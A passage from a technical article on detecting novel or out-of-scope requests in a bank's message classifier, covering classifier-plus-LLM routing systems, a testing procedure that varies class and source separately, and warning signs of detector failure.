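When half of the novel messages are new requests, the tuned detector is the better choice only if *c* exceeds 20. But if the bank wants its classifier to answer known requests in any style, accepting them is not a miss, so *c* is effectively infinite. The tuned detector, or an ensemble of tuned models, is then better than GNOME.

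To estimate *s*, the bank has to label a random sample of all its traffic. A sample of flagged messages would overrepresent whichever kind of shift the current detector catches best.

### Passing uncertain messages to a language model

Most of the recent combined systems for text pair a small classifier with a large language model. The classifier classifies the messages for which its confidence is high and sends the rest to the language model.

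*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024; a different Arora from the 2021 paper on types of shift) used a sentence encoder with contrastive fine-tuning as the first stage. The encoder processed each request up to 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the system sent the request to a language model when the predictions disagreed. On data from familiar sources, the combined system's average F1 was about two points below that of the language model alone, with roughly half the delay.

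*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) measures disagreement between five fine-tuned BERT models. It also shortens the language model's list of options by keeping only the most likely classes, adding them until their total probability reaches a set threshold. A shorter list makes the choice easier, but if the correct class is missing, the language model may reject a request that the system supports.

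The system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* is closer to a distance detector. Its first stage reconstructs a message's embedding from typical training embeddings and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B then classifies the uncertain cases. When the language model handled all 6,492 real messages from a deployed assistant, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40% to 70%. Only about half of its rejections were correct, both before and after fine-tuning.

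A language model can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it never sees a new request that the first stage accepts. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of new requests, and the language model misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) m₂

With GNOME's 36.1% as m₁ and an assumed 20% as m₂, the total is 49%. The first stage therefore needs a lower threshold than a detector working alone, so that it passes on many more messages, including many ordinary ones. Consistent with this, average F1 on three public datasets rose from 72.2% to 76.1% as the system sent more messages to the language model, but sending all of them gave 75.7%.

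Both stages can fail when the source of the text changes. Arora, Jain and Merugu trained on requests to a shopping assistant and tested on questions from a forum, which also covered more kinds of product. Claude 3 Haiku, given the assistant's training examples in its prompt, caught 59% of the assistant's out-of-scope requests but only two of 56 on the forum. Routing also helped less on the forum, where it closed only a sixth of the gap in F1 between the encoder and Haiku, compared with about half on the assistant's own requests. This suggests that the encoder was often confident and wrong on the forum questions. In 2026 Xu and colleagues criticised such systems for this instability under distribution drift and for the cost of running them.

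### A test procedure

The forum result would be invisible in a test that used only one source. A useful test for a bank has to vary the class and the source separately:

1. **Hold out whole classes.** Remove them before any training, including contrastive training and the fitting of an erasure map. Keep near-duplicates such as "lost card" and "stolen card" on the same side of the split.
2. **Hold out a source.** For example, train on web chat and keep phone transcripts for testing. Use the same mix of request types and similar message lengths in both.
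3. **Set aside separate novelties for tuning.** Use other held-out classes, and another source if there is one, to choose the encoder, loss, stopping point and distance. Leave the test novelties alone until these choices are final.
4. **Set the threshold on known messages only**, using validation messages from the familiar source.
5. **Report every combination of class and source separately**, along with the classifier's accuracy on known requests from the new source.
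6. **Repeat with different held-out classes.** Five splits are a reasonable minimum. Compare detectors on the same splits and report how much the difference between them varies.
7. **Recheck the threshold on new ID data** before deployment and regularly afterwards.

An invented result shows why the fifth step matters. These are the percentages of messages that two detectors accept:

| Test messages | Detector A | Detector B |
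|---|---|---|
| Known requests, web chat | 95% | 95% |
| Known requests, phone | 90% | 30% |
| Unknown requests, web chat | 35% | 75% |
| Unknown requests, phone | 20% | 10% |

Detector B accepts three-quarters of the unknown requests in familiar wording and stops most of the phone calls that the bank could have handled. Yet it looks better if we pool the last three rows as "OOD", with an FPR95 of 38% compared with 48%. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of OOD data affected results in image tests more than the choice of detection method.

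Small samples make both the measured miss rate and the threshold imprecise. With 100 unknown requests and a true miss rate of 36%, the measured rate has a standard error of about five points, as large as many of the gains reported for contrastive losses. If the bank sets the threshold on 200 validation messages, the detector may accept anywhere from about 92% to 98% of later known messages, even when nothing about those messages has changed. With 1,000 validation messages, the range narrows to roughly 94% to 96%.

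After deployment, a rise in the share of flagged messages can come from new requests, a new style or a threshold that no longer fits. Labelling a sample is the only way to identify the cause.

### Signs of failure

Several patterns suggest that a detector has not learned to respond to new meaning, or that its gain will not last:

- **The gain appears only when the OOD texts come from another task.** *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found this pattern with images. Training on extra outlier images gave a large boost on small, easy benchmarks. On larger ones that isolate new classes, it reached an average AUROC of 80.8% at best, compared with 84.1% for plain cross-entropy.
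- **The score follows message length.** Check the correlation between the two on known messages, then repeat the test with texts of matched length. GNOME itself gives reason for caution. Without the film reviews, it recovers 68% of the loss on background shift rather than 86%.
- **Some held-out class has an AUROC below 50%.** A good average over the other classes will hide this.
- **The detector catches more unknown requests but ruins the answers to known ones.** In one of Arora, Jain and Merugu's tests, a method that compared the language model's internal representations with training examples raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 21% to 95%. Accuracy on supported requests fell from 69% to 41%. F1 nearly doubled all the same, because about 68% of the test messages were out of scope.
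- **The best settings change from split to split.** Any advantage then probably depends on which classes the test happened to hold out.
- **False alarms concentrate in a few request types or groups of customers.** An overall false-alarm rate of 5% is compatible with flagging 40% of the messages from one group, if that group sends a tenth of the traffic and the rest are almost never flagged.
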